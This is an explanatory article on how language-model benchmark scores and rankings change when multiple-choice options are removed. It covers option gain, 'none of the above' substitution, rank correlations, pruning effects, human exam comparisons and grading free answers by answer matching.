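LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, lists numbered statements in the question and offers options such as "i and iii". Shown only these options, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. Ovcharov concludes that questions in this format can't give the answer away, but hiding the question also hid the statements, where any clues would be. A fairer test would show the statements and hide only what the question asks about them.

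## Measuring how far scores fall when the options are removed

To measure how much the options help, researchers can put each question to the same model twice, once with the options and once without. Both scores in this paired design come from the same questions, so a difference in topic can't explain a difference in score. Huang and colleagues used this method for long recordings, and other researchers have used it for mathematics, medicine and news.

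### What has to stay the same

Suppose a question asks which planet in the solar system has the shortest day and offers Mars, Jupiter, Venus and Neptune. Its paired version is the same question without the list. Before a researcher can credit the list with a difference in score, several other things have to match in the two runs:

- the wording of the question
- the version of the model and its settings
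- how much the model may reason, and which tools it may use
- the number of attempts

The two formats can't be graded in the same way, because a person or a program has to decide whether a free answer such as "the gas giant with the red spot" counts as Jupiter. A stricter grader will find a larger gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores, even if the model's answers are the same.

Some questions also depend on their options. "Which of the following is a noble gas?" has several right answers if the list is removed. In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown dropped questions that contained phrases like "which of the following" or ended in mid-sentence. That left about 63% of the questions in one large group of multiple-choice tests and 7,130 of the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. They acknowledge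 that the filter probably removed some usable questions.

Rewording questions to work without options lets researchers keep more of them. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword the last sentence of each medical question, so that "which step is" became "what is". They kept 1,259 of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 895 of 1,089 from the medical parts of MMLU. But the reworded questions no longer exactly match the multiple-choice versions.

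With either method, the measured gap applies only to questions that are still usable without their options. Most of these have one short, definite answer, so the gap is weak evidence about essays, plans or proofs.

### Option gain

Part of any gap comes from guessing. If a model answers a share A of the questions correctly without options, then those answers plus blind guesses at the rest would earn it this score with k options:

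A + (1 − A)/k = A(k − 1)/k + 1/k

The option gain is the model's multiple-choice accuracy minus the accuracy expected if it guessed blindly on the questions it misses without options. For example, if a model scores 60% without options and 90% with four, blind guessing on the other 40% would add 10 points, for a total of 70%. The option gain is therefore 90 − 70, or 20 points, and guessing accounts for the other 10 points of the 30-point gap.

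Option gain measures any help a model gets from the options, including legitimate help. Raman and his coauthors use the same formula but call the result "exploitation", which suggests that the model has done something illegitimate even when it hasn't. Suppose the model knows enough about each of the remaining questions to rule out two of the four options. It then guesses correctly half the time and scores 80%, which gives an option gain of 10 points from partial knowledge alone. A model can also gain legitimately by noticing that its own answer isn't on the list and finding its mistake.

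The option gain also has a maximum of (1 − A)(k − 1)/k, which a model reaches with a perfect multiple-choice score. With four options, a model that scores 60% without them can gain at most 30 points, while one that scores 90% can gain at most 7.5. A strong model may therefore have a small option gain only because its score without options was already high.

Option gain can also be negative. On the HumanEval problems, GPT-4o scored 90.2% when it wrote programs and 75.0% when it chose from given ones. Guessing on the problems it failed would have raised its writing score to 92.7%, so its option gain was about −18 points.

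### Twenty-seven models on fifteen tests

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 question sets covering school science, general knowledge, medicine, competition mathematics, economics and the output of Python programs. Some sets were originally multiple-choice and the rest were open-ended. For most of the open-ended sets, the researchers used existing multiple-choice versions, whose makers had collected wrong answers from 60 openly available models.

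They presented the questions in several ways:

| Version | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options only | Reasons about the options with the question hidden, then chooses |
| Question only | Reasons, then gives a free answer |
| Question with options | Sees both from the start, reasons, then chooses |
| Question, then options | Reasons to a free answer, then sees the options and chooses |

In some runs they also replaced one of the options with a statement that no other option was correct.

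Every model with more than about 50 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when it saw the options from the start than when it saw only the question. Raman and colleagues report even larger gaps for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 can't have had a gap that large, because it scored 77.3% on the free-answer version, which left at most 22.7 points to gain.

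Guessing alone didn't account for the gaps, since nearly every model scored higher with options than its answers without options plus blind guessing would have earned. Reasoning models generally gained the most from options, but the three reasoning models with the largest gains all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly because nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that did better without options had less to gain.

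When a model works out an answer that isn't listed, it can pick the closest option. This explains most of the cases where some small models answer a question correctly with options but incorrectly without them, but it doesn't explain most of these cases for reasoning models. Raman and colleagues found that the correct option was the one closest to the model's free answer in only about 23% of such cases for reasoning models. Across all the models, the share ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5 14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

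According to the lay summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses also often gives a misleading picture of its actual mistake. Someone who uses these choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses may therefore fix the wrong problems.

It is clearer that a gap exists than how large it is, because a simple program graded the free answers. It compared numbers after rounding and checked whether two formulas were algebraically equal. Under the grading code in the paper, if the correct answer is 3.14, then 3.1 passes but 3 fails. A model that had rounded its result to 3 could easily have chosen 3.14 from a list. The researchers left out questions whose correct answers the program couldn't read, but the program could still reject a model's correct answer if it was written in an unexpected form.

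### Reasoning before seeing the options

When the model sees the options also matters. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-form answers if the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options. The model works on the question alone and writes an answer, then sees the options and must immediately name a letter, so it has no chance to work backwards from them.

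One study compared models' accuracy when they saw the options before reasoning with their accuracy when they saw them only after answering freely. It first subtracted the score each model could get by seeing only the options. In the options-last version, it counted a question as correct if either the model's free answer or its later choice was right. All but one of the models still did better when they could reason with the options in view.

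This evidence comes mainly from models without built-in reasoning, because a reasoning model can't be made to answer with just a letter. It starts reasoning again when it sees the options and can use them to revise its answer. The exceptions were the Qwen3 models, which have a switch that turns reasoning off. With reasoning off at the second stage, their scores fell more from the change in timing than those of any model without built-in reasoning. For reasoning models that lack such a switch, the method does little to stop them from using the options this way.

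A test maker can prevent a model from working backwards from the options by never showing them. Cocchieri and colleagues collected free-form answers and had a different language model match each one to an option. The result then depends on the matching. In a sample of 300 answers, human annotators agreed with the match 95.5% of the time.

"Good proxy" also has a narrow meaning here. Raman and colleagues compared multiple-choice scores with free-answer scores on the same short questions. They didn't test whether either score predicts how well a model does on longer tasks.

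### Taking only the correct answer away

A less drastic change is to keep the options but replace the correct one with "none of the above". A model that works out the answer should choose this option, while one that picks the most plausible of the listed answers will get the question wrong.

If "none of the above" were always correct, a model could learn to pick it every time. Raman and colleagues therefore made it the correct choice in one out of every k questions, where k is the number of options, so it was correct a quarter of the time with four options. In the other questions, it replaced a wrong option. Because they shuffled the options, they worded it as "No other option is correct".

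With the question hidden, this change removed much of what the models had been using. The reasoning models' lead over the other models shrank from 12.6 points on the ordinary options to 5.3 points. The reasoning models also chose "none" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the other models, though it was right only 25% of the time. In their reasoning, they often treated the question as a trick, with "none" as the likely answer.

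When reasoning models answered a question freely before seeing a list in which "none" sometimes replaced the correct answer, most scored 2 to 15 points lower than they had with ordinary options. When the correct answer was missing, DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none" in 58% of cases and a wrong option in the other 42%. It wrongly chose "none" in only 6% of the cases where the correct answer was listed, so it clearly wasn't choosing "none" at random.

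The change has a larger effect on some medical tests. Cocchieri and colleagues put each question to 11 models in seven versions. One asked for a free answer, and the others changed details such as the labels or the position of the correct option. Replacing the correct option with "None of the provided options" caused the largest drop for models of every size. GPT-5 mini scored 64.1% on that version and at least 80.8% on each of the others. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, scored 5.9% on the same version. GPT-5 mini answered all seven versions correctly for only 58.0% of the questions.

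In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a similar change to questions that their models had already answered correctly. All eight models often failed to choose "None of the above" when it became the right answer. When the researchers removed that option and told the models to say if nothing on the list was correct, most gave the right response less than 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that models strongly prefer to choose an available option, which would be dangerous in a clinic. They didn't ask for free answers, so their results can't show how well the models would have done without a list. The scores could also only fall, because the models had answered all the original questions correctly.

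Some of these apparent failures may be defensible answers. If a question asks for the most likely diagnosis and the best answer is removed, a doctor might reasonably choose the second best. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct answer in 100 medical questions with "None of the other answers" and asked a clinical expert to confirm that this was now the only correct choice. The expert confirmed it for only 68 questions. If other sets of medical questions are similar, replacing answers automatically could leave a large share of questions with a doubtful answer key.

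### Harder options

Test makers often respond to high scores by adding more and harder options. Raman and colleagues tested this approach on four-option MMLU and ten-option MMLU-Pro, hiding the questions and using normalised scores.

Most models could exploit the answer options in MMLU-Pro, but less than those in MMLU. Models without built-in reasoning generally scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, though two Mistral models scored higher on it than on MMLU. Reasoning models exploited the options in MMLU-Pro more than the other models exploited those in MMLU, so progress in reasoning more than offset the harder options.

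Raman and colleagues conclude that harder options don't reliably solve the problem. The evidence supports this, although harder options did lower the options-only score for most models. Because MMLU and MMLU-Pro also contain different questions, a cleaner experiment would give the same questions first with four options and then with ten.

### News chatbots

Commercial chatbots show a smaller gap on recent news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on questions that a language model wrote from same-day BBC reports in six languages. The questions had five options, and the chatbots could search the web. Over two weeks in February 2026, the best four scored above 90%.

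To check how much the options had helped, the researchers ran the questions from one later day in both formats, which gave 850 pairs. Three language models separately graded the answers given without options. The chatbots averaged 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on the grader.

Guessing among five options would raise free-response scores of 70.2% and 71.1% to 76.2% and 76.9%. Guessing therefore accounts for six points of the gap, and the option gain was the remaining 10 to 11. GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, fell 22 points without options, while Grok 4 fell 13 and Gemini 3 Pro fell 11. Gemini 3 Pro's figure isn't strictly comparable because it answered only 100 of the 150 questions, in four of the six languages.

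Another experiment in the study suggests one reason the options help. With web search turned off, the chatbots still scored 51% to 61% on multiple-choice questions, although the news was more recent than their training data and chance was 20%. They may already have known some answers, since a few questions asked about background facts, such as when a Turkish district was founded. But they also seem to have been good at judging which of five details was most plausible. The researchers had designed the distractors, which included near-miss numbers and misattributed quotes, to prevent this.

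Suzgun and colleagues treat their multiple-choice scores as an upper bound. They expect real users to get worse answers than even the free-answer scores suggest, because people rarely word their questions as precisely as test writers do.

### Medical questions, with people as a comparison

A fall in a model's scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's scores would fall on the same questions. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) measured both. Three older models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, scored an average of 39.4 percentage points lower on free-response medical questions than on the paired multiple-choice ones, while people scored 22.3 points lower.

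If the free questions were vague or the grading was strict, people's scores should have fallen too. The drop in their scores therefore gives a rough idea of how much any test-taker loses from the change of format, and the models lost 17 points more. But that difference isn't a precise measure of how much more the models relied on the options, because guessing helps weaker test-takers more. With four options, blind guessing adds 15 points to a free score of 40% and only 5 points to one of 80%, so comparing option gains would be fairer than comparing falls.

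Singh and colleagues also hid the text of the questions a piece at a time. When only the options remained, the models still scored 6.7 points above chance on average, and GPT-4o reached 37.3%. Their free-response scores fell to almost zero, as expected without a question.

Medical schools have long had similar concerns about multiple choice. Newble and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions appeared to overestimate students' clinical ability, and recommended that written final exams consist mostly of free-response questions. The results from Singh and colleagues suggest that the format inflated these models' scores more than it inflates people's.

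*ReMedQA* suggests a much smaller gap for newer models. Apart from the version without a correct option, GPT-5 mini scored between 80.8% and 90.6% on the seven versions, so removing the options lowered its score by less than ten points. The drop was less than seven points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than six for GPT-OSS 120B. These models are stronger than the three that Singh and colleagues tested, which leaves less room for a fall, but the grading was also more lenient. A free answer counted as correct if it matched the correct option better than it matched the others. If it matched none of them, a second language model checked whether it was correct anyway.

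### Art history

The largest falls come from a study that didn't use a paired design. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art history questions in seven formats, taken from Italian school exercises and American exams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer but 23.9% on filling in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and 6.2% on finding the incorrect words in a passage.

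In a study by Spinaci and colleagues, 12 models got an average of about 83% of the single-answer multiple-choice questions right and about 57% of the open blanks. But the formats used different questions. More than half of the single-answer multiple-choice questions were in English, while every question in the other formats was in Italian and about Renaissance painting. After using a statistical model to adjust for language and for whether a question came with an image, Spinaci and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer on open blanks were 0.43 times the odds on single-answer multiple choice. Still, this kind of adjustment can't show how the models would have done on the same questions in another format.

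One result suggests that the missing options weren't the main cause. The adjusted odds were even lower, at 0.26, for blanks with a word bank to choose from. If the models struggled mainly because they had to recall words, the word bank should have helped. The difference may come from grading, since the researchers accepted near matches for the open blanks but required exact matches for the word bank. The two formats also used different passages.

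When Spinaci and colleagues asked the models to justify their answers in a few sentences, scores on the word-bank questions changed by between −35 and +41 points, depending on the model. Asking for a justification is unlikely to change a model's knowledge that much, so these scores probably depend heavily on how well each model handles the required answer format.

Spinaci and colleagues conclude that single-format tests systematically overestimate what models can reliably do. Their results show that a high multiple-choice score doesn't guarantee success on other exercises, but they can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from having to produce an answer.

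### Lost ability, strict grading or a vague question

Removing the options can lower a score for three reasons. The model may be unable to produce an answer that it could recognise among the options. It may produce a correct answer that the grader rejects. Or the question may no longer make clear what kind of answer is expected.

An example from *ReMedQA* shows how easily a question becomes vague without its options. A scientist watches a heart muscle cell beating in a dish, and the question asks for the most direct necessary component of relaxation. The options are an influx of sodium, an influx of calcium from the cell's internal store, an influx of calcium from outside, and an efflux of calcium, which is the correct answer. These show that the question is about the direction in which ions move. Without them, a model might write that the cell pumps calcium back into its internal store,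 which is how a heart muscle cell removes most of the calcium. That answer is more specific than the key, but a strict grader could mark it wrong because it doesn't mention calcium leaving the cell.

News questions have a similar problem. Suzgun and colleagues describe a case in which English-language sources put Indians at 10–12% of the world's merchant seafarers, while the BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%. A free answer of 10–12% doesn't match the key, even though published sources support it. If the question came with a list of options that included 7% but nothing near 10–12%, a chatbot could tell that its figure was not the expected answer and search again. The free version is therefore harder, because the chatbot has to guess which source the question writer had in mind.

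Using several graders helps with only some of these problems. The three models that graded the news answers agreed on 805 of the 850, so random disagreement between graders can't explain a 16-point gap. But all three used the same answer key and would probably have rejected the same well-sourced answers that differed from it.

Some free-answer formats measure something other than correctness. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues asked models the same questions about the Igbo culture of southern Nigeria with and without options. In the free version, the models explained the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences, and native speakers scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on four scales, including factual fidelity and quality of language. These scores give a fuller picture of what a model can do, but their average can't be subtracted from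 a percentage of correct choices, so no option gain can be calculated.

To avoid vagueness, Raman and colleagues recommend writing questions that make sense without their options and have one standard free-form answer. They also advise reporting a model's reasoning score separately from its score for choosing an option. These steps make the gap easier to interpret, but requiring one standard answer rules out questions that have several good ones.

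### When the options lower the score

Models can also score lower on multiple choice than on open-ended questions. Cocchieri and colleagues found that small models often did better with free answers, and suggest that wrong options distracted them. The forgiving grading may also have raised the free-answer scores, because a language model could match a vague answer to the correct option. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of ear, nose and throat studies, also reports worse results on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. But it lists single-choice questions separately, so its multiple-choice questions probably had several correct options, which makes them harder.

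Sometimes a model knows the answer but gives the wrong letter. When Raman and colleagues had models answer freely and then name an option, Llama 3 8B gave a correct free answer followed by a wrong option 0.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5 32B did so 67.5% of the time. Because a wrong letter after a correct free answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, the researchers counted a question as correct if either response was right.

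In other cases the model chooses correctly and the grading program misreads its answer. MMLU took the most likely letter as the answer. This can go wrong with a chatbot that starts its replies with "Sure" or "The answer is", because the letter most likely to come first may differ from the one it goes on to choose. A pattern search, like the one in *CodeMMLU*, can miss a correct choice whose wording doesn't fit the pattern. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Cocchieri and colleagues, found that accuracy varies with the wording of the prompt and the method of extracting answers. Raman and colleagues cite it as evidence that multiple choice can lower scores.

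Removing the letters may reduce this problem. In one version of *ReMedQA*, models had to write out the text of their chosen option instead of its letter. Their answers in this version matched their free answers more often than in any other multiple-choice version.

Formatting can lower scores even in a carefully run test. In the two-week news study, Suzgun and colleagues attributed 137 of 1,497 errors to replies that contained the right information in a form their program couldn't score. These errors lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point.

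The effect was far larger in the Igbo study. Uzor and colleagues limited two reasoning models, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B, to 300 tokens per multiple-choice answer, including hidden reasoning. Both models often reached the limit before writing a reply. Out of 19,536 replies, the larger model returned 5,640 empty ones and the smaller model 11,826. When the researchers asked the larger model those questions again with a limit of 4,000 tokens, it chose an option every time. They couldn't retest the smaller model because the provider had stopped offering it on its shared service. Its empty replies were counted as wrong, so its score couldn't exceed about 39%, regardless of its knowledge of Igbo culture.

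## Whether multiple-choice scores still rank systems correctly

People often test models to find out which is best, and for that they only need the order to be right. If showing the options raised every model's score by ten points, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be correct.

Blind guessing doesn't change the order either. With four options, it turns a free-answer score of A into 0.25 + 0.75A on average, which only narrows the gap between models. A 10-point lead becomes 7.5 points. Luck aside, the order changes only if the weaker model has a large enough advantage in option gain, the help it gets from the options beyond guessing. The scores in this example are invented:

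| Model | Multiple choice | Free answers | Option gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 72% | 12 points |
| B | 85% | 56% | 18 points |
| C | 80% | 60% | 10 points |
| D | 60% | 36% | 8 points |

All four models score 19 to 29 points lower without options, but only B and C swap ranks. C leads B by 4 points in free answers. Guessing alone would narrow that lead to 3 points in multiple choice, but the options also help B by 8 points more than C, so B leads by 5.

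### What a correlation across models shows

Researchers usually summarise a comparison like this with a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line, and here it is 0.95. Spearman's correlation does the same with the models' ranks and comes to 0.80. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs in the same order in both formats, minus the number that are not, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is the easiest to interpret because, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, or one in six here.

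Readers can't tell from any of these figures which pair is in the wrong order. Someone choosing between B and C would pick the wrong model even if the correlation were high.

The figures also depend on which models are compared. Spearman's correlation falls to 0.50 without D, and rises to 0.98 when four much weaker models that rank in the same order in both formats are added. B and C are in the wrong order every time. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a real case of uneven agreement between rankings. When 29 models took two different sets of Swedish questions, the top models kept their order across the sets, but middle and lower-ranked models often swapped places.

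Some systems would swap ranks even if the format stayed the same, because every test has a limited number of questions. *BenchBrowser* (2026) controls for this by drawing two random samples from one benchmark and measuring how well the two rankings agree. If the rankings from two samples of free-answer questions correlate at only 0.9, a correlation of 0.9 between free-answer and multiple-choice rankings is no evidence that the format matters.

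A high correlation across models also doesn't mean that each model gets the same questions right in both formats. In *CodeMMLU*, models often got a question right in one format and wrong in the other.

### Small models during training

Hangya and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that converted tests can rank models. They wanted to follow a model's progress during training using little compute, so they tested checkpoints of eight base models, which are copies saved at different points in training. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters and had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained as chatbots. The tests covered school maths, code, trivia and reading.

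A program took each option in turn, without showing the models the full list, and calculated the probability the model gave to that text as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length. The option with the highest adjusted probability counted as the model's choice. The researchers also tried a method that needed even less computation, which ignored the wrong options and added up the log-probabilities of the correct answers.

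Each model is ranked by its average result across its checkpoints. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the ranking by free answers and each of the other rankings.

| Test | Written distractors | Random distractors | Correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| Reading (SQuAD 2.0) | not tested | 0.80 | 0.80 |
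| Code (HumanEval, six languages) | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.43 |

On trivia, scoring models only by the probability they gave the correct answer almost reversed their ranking. That probability fell during training even as the models got better at trivia, and Hangya and colleagues don't know why. Comparing it with the probabilities of wrong options corrected the ranking, even when those options were as absurd as "Chicago Bears" for a question about a country.

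The multiple-choice scores also tracked each model's progress during training fairly well. Across a model's checkpoints, their average Pearson correlation with free-answer scores was 0.71 for maths and 0.86 or 0.87 for the other subjects. The correlation was lower for maths because the multiple-choice score rose early and then levelled off, while the free-answer score jumped late in training. When the options gave only the final number, without the working, the multiple-choice scores reflected the late jump better.

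Replacing an open-ended test with a different test of the same ability was riskier than converting the original to multiple choice. MMLU ranked the models almost the same way as TriviaQA, with a correlation of 0.90. But results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had a correlation of −0.30 with free-answer results on SQuAD.

The main benefit was speed. Generating a free answer takes one pass through the model per token, while scoring an option takes a single pass. Hangya and colleagues report an average time saving of more than 35-fold, but it varied widely. Code tests took 0.9 minutes instead of 115, while maths took 7 minutes instead of 15. The reported times for all four tests add up to 23 minutes instead of 232, a tenfold saving.

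The rankings cover very few models. The researchers give a p-value of 0.04 for each correlation of 0.90, which is what five models would produce, whereas eight would give about 0.002. If there were only five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that one neighbouring pair swapped places, and 0.80 could mean that two pairs did.

The models tested were also all small base models, and Hangya and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently. The scoring method matters too, because a model that never sees the options together can't compare them or work backwards from them. Reasoning models do both, so these results are weak evidence of how well an ordinary multiple-choice test would rank them.

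Hangya and colleagues suggest still testing free answers occasionally and estimating the scores in between. Using a model's three previous checkpoints, they predicted its next free-answer score from its multiple-choice score with an average error of at most 5.4 percentage points. The predicted scores ranked the models well on most tests but poorly on maths, where the correlation was 0.48 at best.

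### Leaderboards of finished models

Chandak and colleagues compared rankings of 17 finished models, including commercial chatbots and models with built-in reasoning. They used 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Two people had checked that each question made sense without its options and had only one correct answer. The models answered every question both with and without the options, and a language model checked the answers written without options against the correct ones.

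The rankings changed noticeably when the answer options were removed, and several of the changes were statistically significant. R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Several smaller commercial models rose, including GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models rose because their developers had optimised them for chat, whereas people often judge open models by their multiple-choice scores. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. R1 Distill Llama 70B may also have fallen because it is a reasoning model. Raman and colleagues found that such models generally gain the most from seeing options.

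Some of the smaller changes may be noise. On 126 questions, a five-point lead is only about six answers, so two similar models could easily swap places by chance. The choice of grader is a less likely explanation, because the rankings didn't change significantly whichever of three models compared the answers.

The choice of questions also made a difference. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B dropped considerably on the full MMLU-Pro set but not on the 493 checked questions. Chandak and colleagues argue that questions that don't work without options only add noise to a ranking. But that noise may not affect every model equally, since some models may be better at guessing what kind of answer a vague question is meant to have. The checked set is also biased, because the checking removed many questions on law, history and psychology.

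Removing the options lowered scores far more consistently than it changed ranks. On GPQA-Diamond, models dropped by more than 20 points without options, and the best free-answer score was about 60%. For a model at 60%, blind guessing accounts for ten points of that drop. A test that looks nearly solved in multiple choice can therefore still separate strong models when they must write their own answers.

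### Models that can choose but not answer

Developers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by pruning (removing some of its parameters), then use multiple-choice tests to check that it still works. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this check is reliable. They removed half of the prunable parameters from Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, and gave it the same questions before and after.

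Each of nine languages had 200 questions, each with a passage to read. In one format, the model wrote a short answer. In the other, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to four options, much as Hangya and colleagues had done.

Average multiple-choice accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.0% to 86.8%. On a smaller set of 100 questions per language, free-answer accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. These drops aren't directly comparable, because guessing alone earns 25% in multiple choice. The researchers therefore divided each drop by the accuracy the model could have lost, which gave losses of 5% in multiple choice and 21% in free answers.

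Pruning lowered free-answer accuracy by only 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili. Wen and colleagues also examined the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. The pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Making the wrong options more similar to the correct answer barely changed the overall rate.

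In many cases the pruned model could still produce the correct answer but no longer gave it first. When it wrote ten varied answers to each question, at least one was correct 56.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Showing it one worked example also helped. In Swahili, this narrowed the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5.

Strict grading may explain part of the loss. A free answer counted as correct only if it contained the expected text. In the researchers' main example, the models were asked when the Azores were discovered. The original model gave the expected answer, "Around 1427", and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is less precise but true if the first answer is. The worked example may have helped partly by showing the model how specific to be.

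Even so, the pruned model got worse at giving the wanted answer, and most of that decline didn't show in its multiple-choice score. This can put models in the wrong order. Suppose another model scores 85% in multiple choice and 45% in free answers. The pruned model would rank above it in multiple choice, with 86.8%, but below it in free answers, with 37.8%.

The same pattern appeared in Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini, models from two other companies. It did not appear in the smaller Qwen3 models, where pruning reduced multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as free-answer accuracy, so a multiple-choice test would have revealed the damage.

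These results are compatible with the high correlations that Hangya and colleagues found. Longer training generally improves a model's ability to both recognise and write answers, so either ability is a good guide to the other. But pruning can damage one much more than the other. A correlation measured across models that differ in one way may therefore not hold for models that differ in another.

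### What human exams show

Educational researchers have studied the same problem for decades by giving people both multiple-choice and open-ended tests. *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place ...?* (Hift, 2014), a review of medical exams, cites a 2003 synthesis by Rodriguez that found an average correlation between the formats of 0.92 when the questions had the same stems and 0.85 when they didn't.

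Using the same question stems in both formats removes differences in content. If the multiple-choice questions are about rivers and the free-answer questions are about mountains, some students will do better on one test because of what they studied. That lowers the correlation between the two sets of scores even if the format has no effect.

Rodriguez's figures are estimates of what the correlation would be if both tests measured without random error. Such error lowers the correlation between actual scores, and his average before correcting for it was 0.67. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, also arrived at 0.67 from 98 correlations in 34 studies. They didn't find a statistically significant effect of matched stems on the correlation, though it was close (p = 0.064).

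The kind of free answer mattered more. Multiple-choice scores correlated at about 0.80 with short written answers but only 0.46 with essays. Subject seems to matter too. Hift describes a study of school exams in which the correlation was 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in US government and 0.74 in English.

Breuer and colleagues also found direct evidence that inflated scores and wrong rankings are separate problems. People scored higher on multiple choice, by 0.65 standard deviations on average. But across the 39 results that reported both figures, the size of this gap was almost unrelated to how closely scores on the two formats correlated (r = −0.03). How far scores fall without options is therefore a poor guide to how much the ranking will change.

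Some researchers conclude that multiple-choice and free-response questions measure the same ability. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990), in *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed an American school computer science exam that used both formats. A statistical model with one underlying ability fitted the results better than a model with a separate ability for each format.

Hift goes further and argues that final medical exams could drop open-ended questions altogether. His main reason is reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Essays take so long to write that an exam can include only a few, and examiners disagree about how to mark them. Hift cites an analysis of university entrance exams in which a 75-minute multiple-choice test was as reliable as a three-hour open-ended one.

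A reliable test of nearly the right ability can rank people better than an unreliable test of exactly the right one. Suppose an essay exam measures the right ability with a reliability of 0.6. Its scores will correlate with that ability at √0.6, or 0.77. If a multiple-choice exam has a reliability of 0.9 and measures an ability that correlates at 0.9 with the right one, its scores will correlate with the right ability at 0.9 × √0.9, or 0.85. Breuer and colleagues found some support for this argument, since multiple-choice scores correlated more strongly with school performance than open-ended scores did (0.38 compared with 0.27).

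The argument is weaker for language models. A model can answer thousands of open-ended questions without tiring, and grading can be cheap and consistent for code or short factual answers. Open-ended tests of models can therefore be more reliable than a three-essay exam.

Human students also tend to have learned the subject in broadly similar ways, whereas AI models can be built very differently, and a model can even be retested after half of its connections have been removed. The high correlations in human testing are good evidence that the format can preserve a ranking, but they can't show that it will do so for such different models.

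### When to trust the ranking

A multiple-choice ranking is most trustworthy for models of the same kind with similar training, such as successive checkpoints of one base model, because their option gains are likely to be similar. It is least trustworthy when some of the models have built-in reasoning, chat training or pruning and others don't.

Whether the ranking holds also depends on the size of the lead. With four options, a model's free-answer lead over a rival equals its multiple-choice lead minus the amount by which its option gain exceeds the rival's, all divided by 0.75. If a model leads by 12 points in multiple choice and its option gain is at most 8 points larger than its rival's, its free-answer lead should be at least (12 − 8)/0.75, or about 5 points. With the same limit on option gains but a multiple-choice lead of only 5 points, either model could be ahead in free answers.

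Multiple-choice scores can misrank even similar models if the developer has used the test to select them. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model that are equally good at free answers but gain between 5 and 15 points from seeing the options. The version with the highest multiple-choice score will be the one that gains the most from the options. Repeating this selection over several generations could steadily raise multiple-choice scores without improving free answers.

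The cheapest way to check the ranking is to give every model a random sample of the questions in both formats. The sample needs to be large enough to tell apart the models that matter most to the decision, because *STRABLE* (2026) shows that, in large benchmarks, disagreement between rankings depends mainly on the two models that are hardest to distinguish. If the leading models rank in the same order in both formats, the developer can use multiple choice for routine comparisons and repeat the check whenever the training method changes.

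## Grading free answers against a reference answer

When a test maker removes the options from a question, the free answers need grading. In answer matching, a language model compares each free answer with a reference answer, meaning one already known to be correct.

### The procedure

A multiple-choice test already contains a reference answer for every question, namely the key. Chandak and colleagues, who make the main case for answer matching, converted MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond in four steps:

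1. Keep the stems that make sense without their options and have only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording.
2. Give each stem to the model under test, without the options, and collect its final answer.
3. Show a second language model, the matcher, the question, the reference answer and the free answer, and ask whether the two answers match.
4. Have people grade a sample of the same answers to check the matcher.

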